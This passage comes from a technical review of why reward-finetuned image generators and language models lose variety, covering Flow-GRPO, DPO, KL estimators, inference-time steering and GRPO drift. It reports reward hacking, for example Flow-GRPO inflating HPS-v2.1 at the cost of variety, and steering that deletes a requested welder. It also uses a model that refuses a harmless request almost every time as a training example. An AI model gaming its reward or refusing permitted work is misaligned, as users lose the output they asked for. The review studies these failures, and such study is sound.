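| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
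| *Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP* | | | | | | |
| DanceGRPO | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.581 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| SRPO | 0.310 | 0.306 | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.659 |

When HPS-v2.1 was the only reward, Flow-GRPO raised it the most but lost three quarters of its style score. Its GenEval score also fell, so it showed both reward hacking and a loss of variety. In Chen and colleagues' examples, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and used the same lighting when asked for black and white. Both methods also failed to draw familiar characters such as Iron Man.

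Adding CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its prompt, reduced most of these losses. The algorithms were the same, so the choice of reward matters. But HPS-v2.1 scores also rose less, so part of the benefit may come from weaker optimisation of that reward.

The policy-gradient methods hacked the reward and the gradient-based SRPO did not, which appears to reverse the 2024 hypothesis. However, training SRPO on HPS-v2.1 alone left that score below the original generator's, and adding CLIP only brought it level, so the results don't show whether SRPO would hack the reward at higher scores. Chen and colleagues' method, D²-Align, also uses the gradient, and it achieved both a higher HPS-v2.1 score (0.343) and more variety than the original FLUX. But it corrects the reward model's bias first, so its success doesn't show that using an uncorrected gradient is safe.

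The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. Backpropagation can raise a reward quickly and find patterns of fine noise that a policy gradient would be unlikely to sample. But policy gradients can also exploit a reward model's broader preferences, such as glossy surfaces or a standard face, and this can reduce variety more than fine noise does. A proper test would finetune the same generator with both kinds of method, using the same reward and penalty, stop both at the same learned reward, and ask people to judge the pictures.

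### Constant entropy, shrinking variety

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show why the entropy bonus that some developers use to preserve variety in language models doesn't work for flow models. Nobody can compute the entropy of the finished pictures, so the natural substitute is the entropy of each denoising step. The noise schedule fixes the width of each step's bell curve, and the curve's entropy is

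H_t = (d/2) × [ 1 + ln(2π s_t²) ]

where d is the number of values in the noisy image and s_t is the standard deviation of the noise added at that step. The network's weights don't appear in the formula. Finetuning moves the centres but not the widths, so the entropy stays the same whatever the generator learns to draw. The entropy of the whole denoising path is constant too, because it is the sum of the step entropies and the entropy of the starting noise.

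Variety can still disappear, as in a simplified example where each picture is a single number. Suppose the last step receives a number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, then adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. If the network leaves the number where it is, the finished numbers have a standard deviation of about 1. If finetuning teaches the network to move every number to zero before the noise is added, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The entropy of the step is −0.88 nats in both cases (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative).

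The loss of diversity is subtler in a real generator such as FLUX, which works on a compressed code for each picture. During training with Flow-GRPO, the variance of these codes stayed almost constant, but the variance of the features that the reward model computes from the pictures fell. Tan and colleagues give the example of a portrait whose eyes become slightly larger, which changes the code although a viewer sees essentially the same face.

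They finetuned FLUX with PickScore, another reward model trained on human choices, then generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. They measured the distances between the pictures with DINO, a separate image network. The last column gives the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different pictures the sample contains.

| Method | PickScore (used in training) | DINO distance | Vendi score |
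|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before finetuning | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Flow-GRPO with step-entropy bonus | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| Flow-GRPO with feature-entropy bonus | 0.239 | 0.69 | 4.52 |

The usual entropy bonus did not make the pictures more varied. The bonus is a constant, so it has no gradient and can affect training only through random error in its estimates. A similar bonus computed from PickScore's features restored most of the variety with almost the same reward. Variety was measured with DINO, which had no part in that bonus, so the improvement isn't just a result of training on the test measure. The KL penalty also preserved some variety, but it removed more than half of the gain in PickScore.

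The usual bonus also failed in other settings. With DDPO, variety kept falling at a bonus weight of 0.05, and a weight of 0.10 soon made training unstable. When a video generator was trained with Flow-GRPO, its videos for each prompt became more alike with or without the bonus.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to reverse KL's tendency to seek modes, but their derivation also allows a simpler explanation. Each update moves the generator towards its previous distribution multiplied by exp(advantage). A single exact update would keep every kind of picture, but the next update starts from the result, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls the generator back towards the reference model. If one kind of picture keeps an advantage 0.1 higher than another's, 100 exact updates multiply its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real updates move only part of the way towards these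 distributions, but repeating them has much the same effect as steadily lowering β.

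## Why do trained models never reach the ideal optimum?

A model could reach the ideal target only if its network could represent every distribution and its training could find the right one. Real networks share their weights across prompts, which rules out most distributions. The model also learns only from the outputs it samples, training stops early, and the penalty applied often differs from the one in the formula. Depending on the shortfall, the model's outputs end up more or less varied than the target's.

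### Fewer weights than answers

A model would need one adjustable number per answer to set every answer's probability separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens, far more than the number of weights in any network. Each weight therefore affects many answers to many prompts, and training that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

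Many developers restrict the policy class further with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a trainable correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Jena and colleagues still found severe mode collapse in image generators finetuned with LoRA. A small policy class can exclude the ideal target and still contain distributions that give nearly the same picture every time.

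A model with a single weight θ shows how this happens. It gives answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely. Raising θ favours A and lowering it favours B, but C's probability always stays between theirs.

Shi and colleagues limit θ in this model to between −2 and 2, and give A and B a reward of 12 each and C a reward of 0. At β = 1, the ideal target splits its probability equally between A and B, leaving about 3 in a million for C. The model can make C rarer only by moving θ away from zero, which favours one good answer over the other. Its best policy gives A 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%, or the same with A and B swapped. This policy is narrower than the target even though the reward is correct and the optimiser is perfect.

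Training against an accurate reward model aims for that policy. DPO instead stays at θ = 0 and gives C a third of the probability. A's wins over C push θ up, B's wins over C push it down equally hard, and the even split between A and B holds it at zero. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO gets stuck at the same point, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient resemble the reward objective's.

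### When DPO fits the wrong comparisons

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give a general account of what DPO does when the policy class is too small. Every policy has an implicit reward, so a limited policy class can express only a limited set of rewards. If the true reward is outside that set, DPO picks the closest one inside it by minimising

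Σ n(i, j) × KL( true chance that i beats j ‖ chance implied by the policy )

where n(i, j) is the number of times the dataset compares answers i and j. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers happened to compare.

Their example uses the same one-weight model but changes the rewards to 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A's reward is 1 higher, so at β = 1 DPO sets θ to 1, which fits those comparisons perfectly. But the same weight makes B, the best answer, much less likely. The table gives the results at β = 1.

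| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing mostly A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, comparing mostly A with B | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Best policy the model can represent | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |
| Ideal target | 24% | 67% | 9% | 2.58 |

DPO can thus make a model worse than it was before training, even with unlimited accurate comparisons and perfect optimisation. Training against a reward model can't make the model worse if the reward model has learned the true reward, because the starting policy is always one of the policies available to the optimiser.

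Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate trainable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset when computing the loss. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing which policy would be best. In the example, the numbers can absorb the amount by which A and B together beat C, which θ can't express, so θ can fit the difference between A and B.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history, where it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons, so the improvement doesn't prove that a limited policy class was the problem. The theory behind AuxDPO also assumes a β large enough to keep the policy close to its starting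 point.

A model with billions of weights can fit any one prompt far better than a model with one weight, but Shi and colleagues explain why a policy may still be harder to fit than a reward. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose one token at a time. To give the first token its ideal probability, the policy needs the average of exp(r/β) over every way the reference model might finish the answer, so the policy can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

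They tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the model's layers and supplied the true reward, but online DPO won when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last part of the reward model. These experiments are small, but their results match the theory's predictions about which limit hurts which method.

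### Answers that training never samples

Even if the network can represent the target, training has to find it. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to an answer's score is

p(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

so a rare answer has a tiny gradient, however good it is.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in a billion times, and its reward is 3 higher than that of every other answer. At β = 0.1, the ideal target multiplies the answer's odds by e³⁰, which raises its probability to 99.99%. But a policy that samples a million answers to this prompt has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it. If the answer is never sampled, policy-gradient training can raise its probability only by accident, when updates on similar answers carry over through shared weights. This limited search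 keeps the model from converging on one bad answer when the high reward is a mistake, but it also keeps the model from learning the answer when it is excellent.

A related problem affects whole prompts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that a prompt's expected gradient is at most

6 L γ s^(2/3)

where L is the answer's length, γ measures how strongly the weights affect the scores of possible next tokens, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If nearly all of those answers score alike, the gradient is close to zero, whether the answers are excellent or terrible.

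This can happen when developers try to reverse a habit. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 999 times in 1,000 and helps once, and that refusing earns a reward of 0 while helping earns 1. The formula for a single answer gives the helpful answer a gradient of about 0.001. If the model already helped half the time, the gradient would be 0.25, about 250 times larger.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the pretrained model's answers all scored about equally badly, and reinforcement learning improved the answers to those prompts little. Controlled experiments ruled out poor exploration as the only cause. The Adam optimiser didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch at once, so the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing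 relative to the others. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus didn't solve it either.

A short phase of supervised finetuning helped, because imitation gives a strong gradient even for answers the model almost never produces. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

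GRPO enlarges small differences in reward within a group of samples by dividing them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but a group with exactly equal rewards provides no learning signal. In practice, training therefore changes a model most on prompts where its answers already differ in reward, whereas the ideal target is defined separately for each prompt.

### Stopping early

Small differences in reward also make training slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward across the starting policy's answers. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the learned reward.

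A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore train a policy poorly if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal scores. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a less accurate reward model whose scores varied more could even produce a better policy than training on the true reward. The same reward model can also give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, which is another reason accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts the trained policy's quality.

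Time also limits how far a policy collapses. Take the earlier case of two equally likely answers with rewards 0.1 apart and a β of 0.001, where the ideal target makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Suppose training follows the exact gradient with steps of size 1, and ignore the penalty, which is weak at this β. If z is the log-odds of the better answer, each step raises z by 0.2 p(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. After t steps,

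2z + e^z − e^−z ≈ 0.2 t

The worse answer's probability falls to 10% after about 66 steps, 1% after 540, 0.1% after 5,100 and 0.01% after 50,000. Each further tenfold drop takes about ten times as long, because the gradient shrinks as the worse answer gets rarer. No practical run would approach the worse answer's probability under the target, which is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Adam and GRPO enlarge small gradients, so real policies may narrow faster.

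Early stopping can therefore explain why models trained with a very small β, such as the image generators of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, keep some variety.

### Penalties that differ from the formula

Reaching the ideal target also requires training to apply the intended KL penalty. The usual estimate of the KL divergence, the average of ln p(y) − ln p_ref(y) over sampled answers, is correct on average, so developers often add it to the loss and let software compute the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds this approach in several open-source releases and shows that the result usually isn't the gradient of the KL divergence. The software treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the weights on which answers the policy samples.

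Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the policy now gives them 90% and 10%. As the first answer's logit rises, the log probabilities of the two answers change at rates of 0.1 and −0.9. The average of these rates over the policy's samples is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero, whereas the gradient of the true KL divergence with respect to the same logit is 0.20. A penalty written this way therefore adds noise but has no average pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of β.

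Another common estimate, often used with GRPO, averages p_ref/p − 1 − ln(p_ref/p). Differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives the gradient of a forward KL instead of the reverse KL the developer intended. Subtracting β(ln p − ln p_ref) from each answer's reward before computing the policy gradient avoids both errors. Because implementations differ, two papers can report the same β for training runs that applied different penalties.

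For diffusion models, nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions of finished pictures, so Jena and colleagues penalise an upper bound, the sum of the divergences of the individual denoising steps. In practice, they penalise the squared difference between the two networks' noise predictions. Two generators could therefore produce the same pictures by different denoising paths and still incur a penalty.

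The same penalty weight also affected generators very differently. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. In theory, a stronger penalty should only bring a generator closer to its original version, so the breakdown is more likely a failure of the optimisation than a property of the ideal target.

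The usual penalty also can't change how often each starting noise occurs. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) describes the resulting error as an extra factor in the optimum that depends on the starting noise. Written out, the optimum is

p(noise, picture) ∝ p_ref(noise, picture) × exp( r(picture)/β ) / h(noise)

where h(noise) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the pictures that this noise can lead to. In the previous section's example with four pictures, h is (7 + 1)/2 = 4 for the half of the noise that leads to A or B, so A's advantage over C and D shrinks from 7 to 7/4.

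If the starting noise determines the whole picture, h cancels the reward exactly. The memoryless noise schedule removes the error in theory, but it requires unlimited noise at the very start. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* therefore caps this initial noise, so real training only approximates the correct schedule.

### One guess at the finished picture

Developers can also aim for the ideal target without finetuning, by steering each denoising step towards a higher reward during generation. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show in *Are we really tilting?* that the usual way of doing this misses the target even in the simplest case. They write the target as p_ref × exp(λr), where the reward scale λ equals 1/β.

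Exact steering needs to know how promising the current noisy picture x is, which they measure by

h(x) = average of exp(λr) over all the finished pictures that could follow from x

At each step, exact steering pushes the picture in the direction that increases ln h(x) fastest. Nobody can compute the average h(x) for a real generator, so developers average over k sampled finished pictures instead, often with a very small k. If k is 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving λ times the reward of the one sampled picture, and the method follows the reward's gradient at that picture.

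To see what this costs, Dandapanthula and Boffi take a generator whose outputs follow a normal distribution and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a peak, r = −(output − peak)². The exact and one-sample methods then have exact solutions. If x is now the reward scale times the original variance, exact steering leaves 1/(1 + 2x) of the variance and moves the mean 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way to the peak. One-sample steering leaves e^(−2x) of the variance and moves the mean by

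√(πx) × e^(−x) × erfi(√x)

where erfi is a standard function related to the normal distribution.

| x | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample | Mean's move, exact | Mean's move, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 1.26 |

A move of 1 puts the mean exactly at the peak. At x = 1, one-sample steering overshoots the peak and leaves less than half the variance it should. The two methods nearly agree when the reward is weak, but the error grows quickly as the reward gets stronger.

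One-sample steering overshoots because it doesn't account for later steps. Early in the process, a noisy picture could still become many different finished pictures, and later steps can favour the better ones, so exact steering pushes gently. One-sample steering pushes 1 + 2λv times as hard as exact steering, where v is the variance of the finished picture given the current noisy one. At x = 1, the push is three times as strong as it should be at the start and correct only at the end.

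The approximation causes this loss of variety, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward hacking even though the reward in their example contains no error. Taking more, smaller denoising steps doesn't help, because that averages out the random error in the guesses but not the systematic error.

The benefit of drawing more samples per step grows slowly. The outputs of k-sample steering provably differ from those of one-sample steering by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 samples to 64 takes eight times as much compute but raises this limit by only 41%.

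The starting-noise error has the opposite effect. If the starting noise determines half of the output's variance, otherwise exact steering at x = 1 moves the mean only 0.50 of the way to the peak and leaves 0.375 of the variance. An imperfect noise schedule can therefore partly offset the overshoot, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no such schedule makes exact steering reach the target.

### Damping the push

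Their correction, reward damping, divides the reward scale by the factor that makes the push too strong:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t)

with v_t = σ²(1 − t)² / ( (1 − t)² + t²σ² )

Here σ² is the original variance, and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. With λ and σ² both at 1, the scale rises from a third of its full value at t = 0 to half at t = 0.5 and the full value at t = 1. For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, this scaling gives exactly the right target without extra computation.

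A smaller constant reward scale can't do the same. At x = 1, if the scale is lowered until one-sample steering leaves a third of the variance, which is the correct amount, the mean still moves 0.77 of the way to the peak instead of the correct 0.67.

Real pictures don't follow a normal distribution, so developers have to tune σ. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1 Dev with several rewards. One reward favoured brightness inside a circle in the top right corner of the picture. For a prompt about a welder, ordinary steering removed the welder to brighten the circle, while damped steering kept the welder and still got a high reward. With ImageReward, ordinary steering produced an archaeologist without the brush specified in the prompt, and damping restored the brush.

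The experiments used a handful of prompts with four pictures per setting, and the researchers chose the reward scale and the damping separately for each prompt. They also steered only five of the 28 denoising steps and rescaled each steering push to a standard size, so their experiments follow the theory only loosely.

### Choosing between distant kinds of picture

One-sample steering can also leave outputs too varied. If a generator can draw two very different kinds of picture, the method's guess at the finished picture is usually of the kind the noisy picture already resembles. Steering then improves the picture within that kind, even if the other kind has a much higher reward.

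Dandapanthula and Boffi show this with a generator that produces positive and negative numbers equally often, in two well-separated clusters, and a reward that is R lower for negative numbers. The reward is flat within each cluster, so its gradient gives no direction for steering. Steering with any finite number of samples still produces a positive number half the time, whereas the ideal target does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)).

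Best-of-n fixes this by starting from several random noises and keeping the output with the highest reward. The chance that at least one of n outputs is positive is 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for four outputs, and the researchers measured 93%. But the result then depends on n instead of λR. If λR is 1, the ideal target gives a positive output 73% of the time, so best-of-4 overshoots it. A smoother reward gives steering some direction, and with one, steering favoured the better cluster even without best-of-n.

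The same weakness appears on a two-dimensional checkerboard with a reward that peaks near its centre. The exact target had a total variance of 0.46, compared with 1.93 for one-sample steering and 1.40 for eight-sample steering.

The researchers prompted FLUX for a roadside diner with a neon sign saying "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward was based on a vision-language model's confidence that the picture clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". The table gives the average probability that this model assigned to a clear sign, across 20 pictures per method.

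| Method | One picture | Best of 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| One-sample steering | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Eight-sample steering | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Damped steering | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Steering with one sample lowered the score it was meant to raise. Choosing the better of two unsteered pictures did at least as well as any method that drew only one, and with 16 pictures the methods were nearly equal. For this prompt, the choice of starting noise mattered more than the steering.

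Dandapanthula and Boffi studied steering and left its extension to preference finetuning for later work. ReFL also follows the reward of a single predicted picture, so it may make a similar error, but their results don't establish that.

### When a better optimiser makes things worse

Whether getting closer to the ideal target would help depends on how varied that target is. If β is so small that the target puts almost all its probability on a single output, limited search and early stopping preserve the model's variety, and a faster optimiser or a longer run would remove more of it. If β is large enough for the target to include many good outputs, a richer policy class or a better estimate could restore variety that the approximation had lost. Developers who improve an optimiser without checking β may therefore get a less varied model, even though the new optimiser optimises the objective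 correctly.

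## Does the collapse come from the objective or the algorithm?

Either the objective or the algorithm can cause the collapse, depending largely on the rewards. If good answers earn different rewards and the KL penalty is weak, the objective causes it, because even a perfect optimiser would end up with little variety. If good answers earn the same reward, a perfect optimiser with a KL penalty would keep them all in their original proportions. A model that drops some of them in this case does so because of the algorithm, whether through its update rule, the model's shared weights or chance in sampling.

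Developers need to know which cause they are dealing with, because a new objective may be unnecessary if the optimiser is at fault.

### Who blames what

The DRaFT paper attributes the collapse to deficiencies in the reward models. Chen et al., who developed D²-Align, take a similar view of image generators. Jena et al. and GX-Chen et al. blame the objective. GX-Chen et al. write on their project page that it causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Liu, Li et al., who proposed DRIFT in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, blame both the objective and the optimisation.

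*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that the usual objective for tasks with checkable answers does not favour any correct answer over another, so chance and the training dynamics determine which ones the model keeps producing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that expected return, the average reward that policy-gradient methods maximise, causes exponential collapse regardless of the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or algorithm.

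Some of these accounts are compatible. For example, a biased reward can explain why glossy pictures score highest, while a small β explains why they receive nearly all the probability. But the claim about expected return conflicts with the formula for the ideal target, and a small example can test it.

### Testing the case against expected return

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8. There is no KL penalty, and training follows the exact gradient, so chance plays no part.

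As the previous section showed, ordinary gradient ascent changes an answer's score at the rate p(y) × (r(y) − average reward). A's score rises at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per unit of time and B's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities therefore grows at 0.04, and A pulls ahead although B is just as good. Sinha and colleagues prove the general rule:

d/dt ln( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

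where a_i is answer i's reward minus the average. The effect is real, and the ideal target doesn't have it, since equal rewards leave the ratio at 5 to 3.

The update rule makes A pull ahead of B. The natural gradient climbs the same objective, but it measures a step by how far the distribution moves instead of how far the scores move, which cancels the factor p(y). The scores of A and B then both rise at 0.2, and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) treats the ordinary and natural gradients as separate algorithms for maximising the same expected reward. Only the ordinary gradient makes A pull ahead, so the objective can't be the cause.

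Under the natural gradient, the log-ratio of two answers grows at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. After time t, the policy is the starting distribution multiplied by exp(t × r) and rescaled, which is the ideal target for β = 1/t. The ratio therefore diverges exponentially when the rewards differ, which matches Sinha and colleagues' summary of their own result, that the log-ratio changes in line with the reward difference. But A and B have equal rewards, so the natural gradient leaves their ratio unchanged. Sinha and colleagues' argument combines the exponential growth produced by the natural gradient with a bias towards common answers that comes from a different algorithm.

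### How fast does the ratio grow?

Even under ordinary gradient ascent, the growth in the example isn't exponential. As the model learns to avoid C, the average reward approaches 1, so A and B have less and less advantage over the average. Let ρ be A's probability divided by B's, and f the chance of a wrong answer. Solving the equations for this example gives

(ρ − 1)³ (ρ + 1) / ρ² = (16/225) × (1 − f)/f

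| Chance of a wrong answer | Time (approximate) | A's probability divided by B's | Growth of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 63 | 3.8 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 570 | 9.5 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01% | 5,300 | 28 | 0.00009 |

Late in training, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows roughly with the square root of time. By time 570, A was 9.5 times as likely as B. If the log-ratio had kept growing at 0.04 per unit of time, A would have been about 13 billion times as likely.

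GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up, but on average it multiplies the rates of learning and drift by the same factor, so A would still be about 3.8 times as likely as B when the model's error rate reached 1%.

Answers with different rewards don't separate exponentially under the ordinary gradient either. In the previous section's example with two such answers, each further tenfold drop in the worse answer's probability took about ten times as long. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a bound of the same form when there is a single best answer. With a step size of 0.4, the average reward after t steps is at most 5/(t c²) below the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best answer has had so far.

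A KL penalty also changes the outcome. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but a penalised objective is no longer expected return. Each answer's reward becomes r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)), so an answer's reward is reduced when its probability exceeds its reference probability. In the example, with β at 0.1, the gradient vanishes only when C has almost no probability and A and B are back at a ratio of 5 to 3, with 62.5% and 37.5%.

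Some algorithms may even favour variety. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) analyses an algorithm that tends towards the more varied of the optimal policies. Its proofs cover only simple linear models with finite sets of states and actions.

A narrower claim still holds. Without a KL penalty, ordinary policy gradients favour correct answers that are already common, even when the reward contains no errors. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which 35 paths lead to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both goals early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, compared with about 83% if it had chosen every path equally often.

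### When every correct policy is optimal

With rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however few different answers it uses. Lochab and colleagues call this indifference. Jena and colleagues' lemma does not settle this case, because the correct answers tie for the highest reward.

In theory, even a very weak KL penalty closes this gap by making the varied policy score higher, but in practice the difference can be tiny. In the example, a policy that gives only A scores 0.47 × β lower than one that keeps A and B at 5 to 3. With β at 0.001, that is less than 0.0005 on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, so noise in training can easily outweigh it.

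Lochab and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of which were correct. The policy had a separate score for each output, so shared weights couldn't affect the results. They trained it for 300 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

When the three correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed onto the most likely one in every run, and the entropy among correct outputs fell to about 16% of its maximum. With a milder imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1, the policy still collapsed onto the same output every time, and entropy fell to 32% of its maximum. When all three started equal, the policy also collapsed in every run, but onto one output three times and onto each of the others once.

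The exact gradient can't explain this last result, because it treats answers the same if they are equally likely and equally good. But a finite batch seldom contains each of them equally often. The training algorithm raises the probability of whichever answer appeared most, which makes that answer more likely to appear in the next batch. An answer that becomes rare then has few chances to recover. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups.

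Lochab and colleagues also argue that the collapse accelerates, but their proof treats the advantage of correct answers as constant. They note elsewhere in the paper that the advantage is zero when every answer in a group is correct. If the model makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no mistake and so produce no update. GRPO's drift therefore slows as the model masters a prompt, and most of the narrowing later in training happens on prompts that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

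Their remedy, UCPO, gives rarer correct answers a larger share of the update. They trained three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and tested them on five benchmarks. Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised the average share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The single-attempt success rate barely changed for two models and fell by 2 points for the smallest.

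### Chance alone can reduce variety

Besides breaking ties, sampling noise can lower expected entropy even when the average update is zero, as Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*.

The analysis starts from a single ideal step, which maximises reward while staying close to the current policy. Like the ideal target, this step multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so the proportions among correct answers don't change. Real training estimates each step from samples, and the errors accumulate because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

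To isolate this effect, they consider a model that trains on its own outputs and gets a reward of 1 for every output. There is nothing to learn, and the average update is zero. Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, and each update moves the log-odds by 0.5 towards the answer it sampled. After one update, the probabilities are 62% and 38%, or the reverse. Each answer's probability still averages 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.66 nats in both cases.

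A reward of −1 for every answer can still lower entropy on average, even though it moves the model away from whatever it samples, which is mostly the common answer. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, giving one 70% of the time, so its entropy is 0.611 nats. If it samples the common answer, the log-odds of that answer fall by 0.3 and entropy rises to 0.657. If it samples the rare answer, the log-odds of the common one rise by 0.7 and entropy drops to 0.465. The drop is less frequent but much larger, so average entropy falls to 0.599. When Huang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of −1 for every answer, they saw the rare, pronounced drops in entropy that this reasoning predicts.

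The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the weights along every possible update, which means roughly that two equal steps in opposite directions lower entropy on average. With two answers and one weight, this holds only until the more likely answer reaches a probability of about 82%. Beyond that point, a small noisy step raises expected entropy slightly. The theorem therefore supports the claim that noise starts a collapse more strongly than the claim that noise completes it.

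Huang and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with and without advantage estimation, which reduces noise by subtracting a typical reward from each sample's reward. Entropy fell less with advantage estimation, although the models reached similar rewards on the training problems. Subtracting an expected reward that doesn't depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged, so this result supports noise as a cause. However, GRPO, one of the methods compared, also rescales the rewards, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

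Under GRPO, the noise stops once the model stops making mistakes, but without a baseline it continues because every correct sample still moves the weights.

### Asked for 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and trained it with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They varied β and the random seed. In all but one of the ordinary runs they describe, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model already preferred.

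GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this collapse to the objective, but under their own formula, answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio at any β. If the original model gave 1 twice as often as 2 among its correctly formatted answers, the ideal target would still give 2 a third of the time. A complete collapse would match the target only if the original model hardly ever gave a correctly formatted 2. They don't report the original ratio in numbers.

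The phrase "most collapse into generating 1's" also implies that some runs collapsed into 2s. A single target can't explain both results, because the original ratio is the same for every run. The update rule could have produced both by amplifying random differences in sampling, as it did in Lochab and colleagues' simulation.

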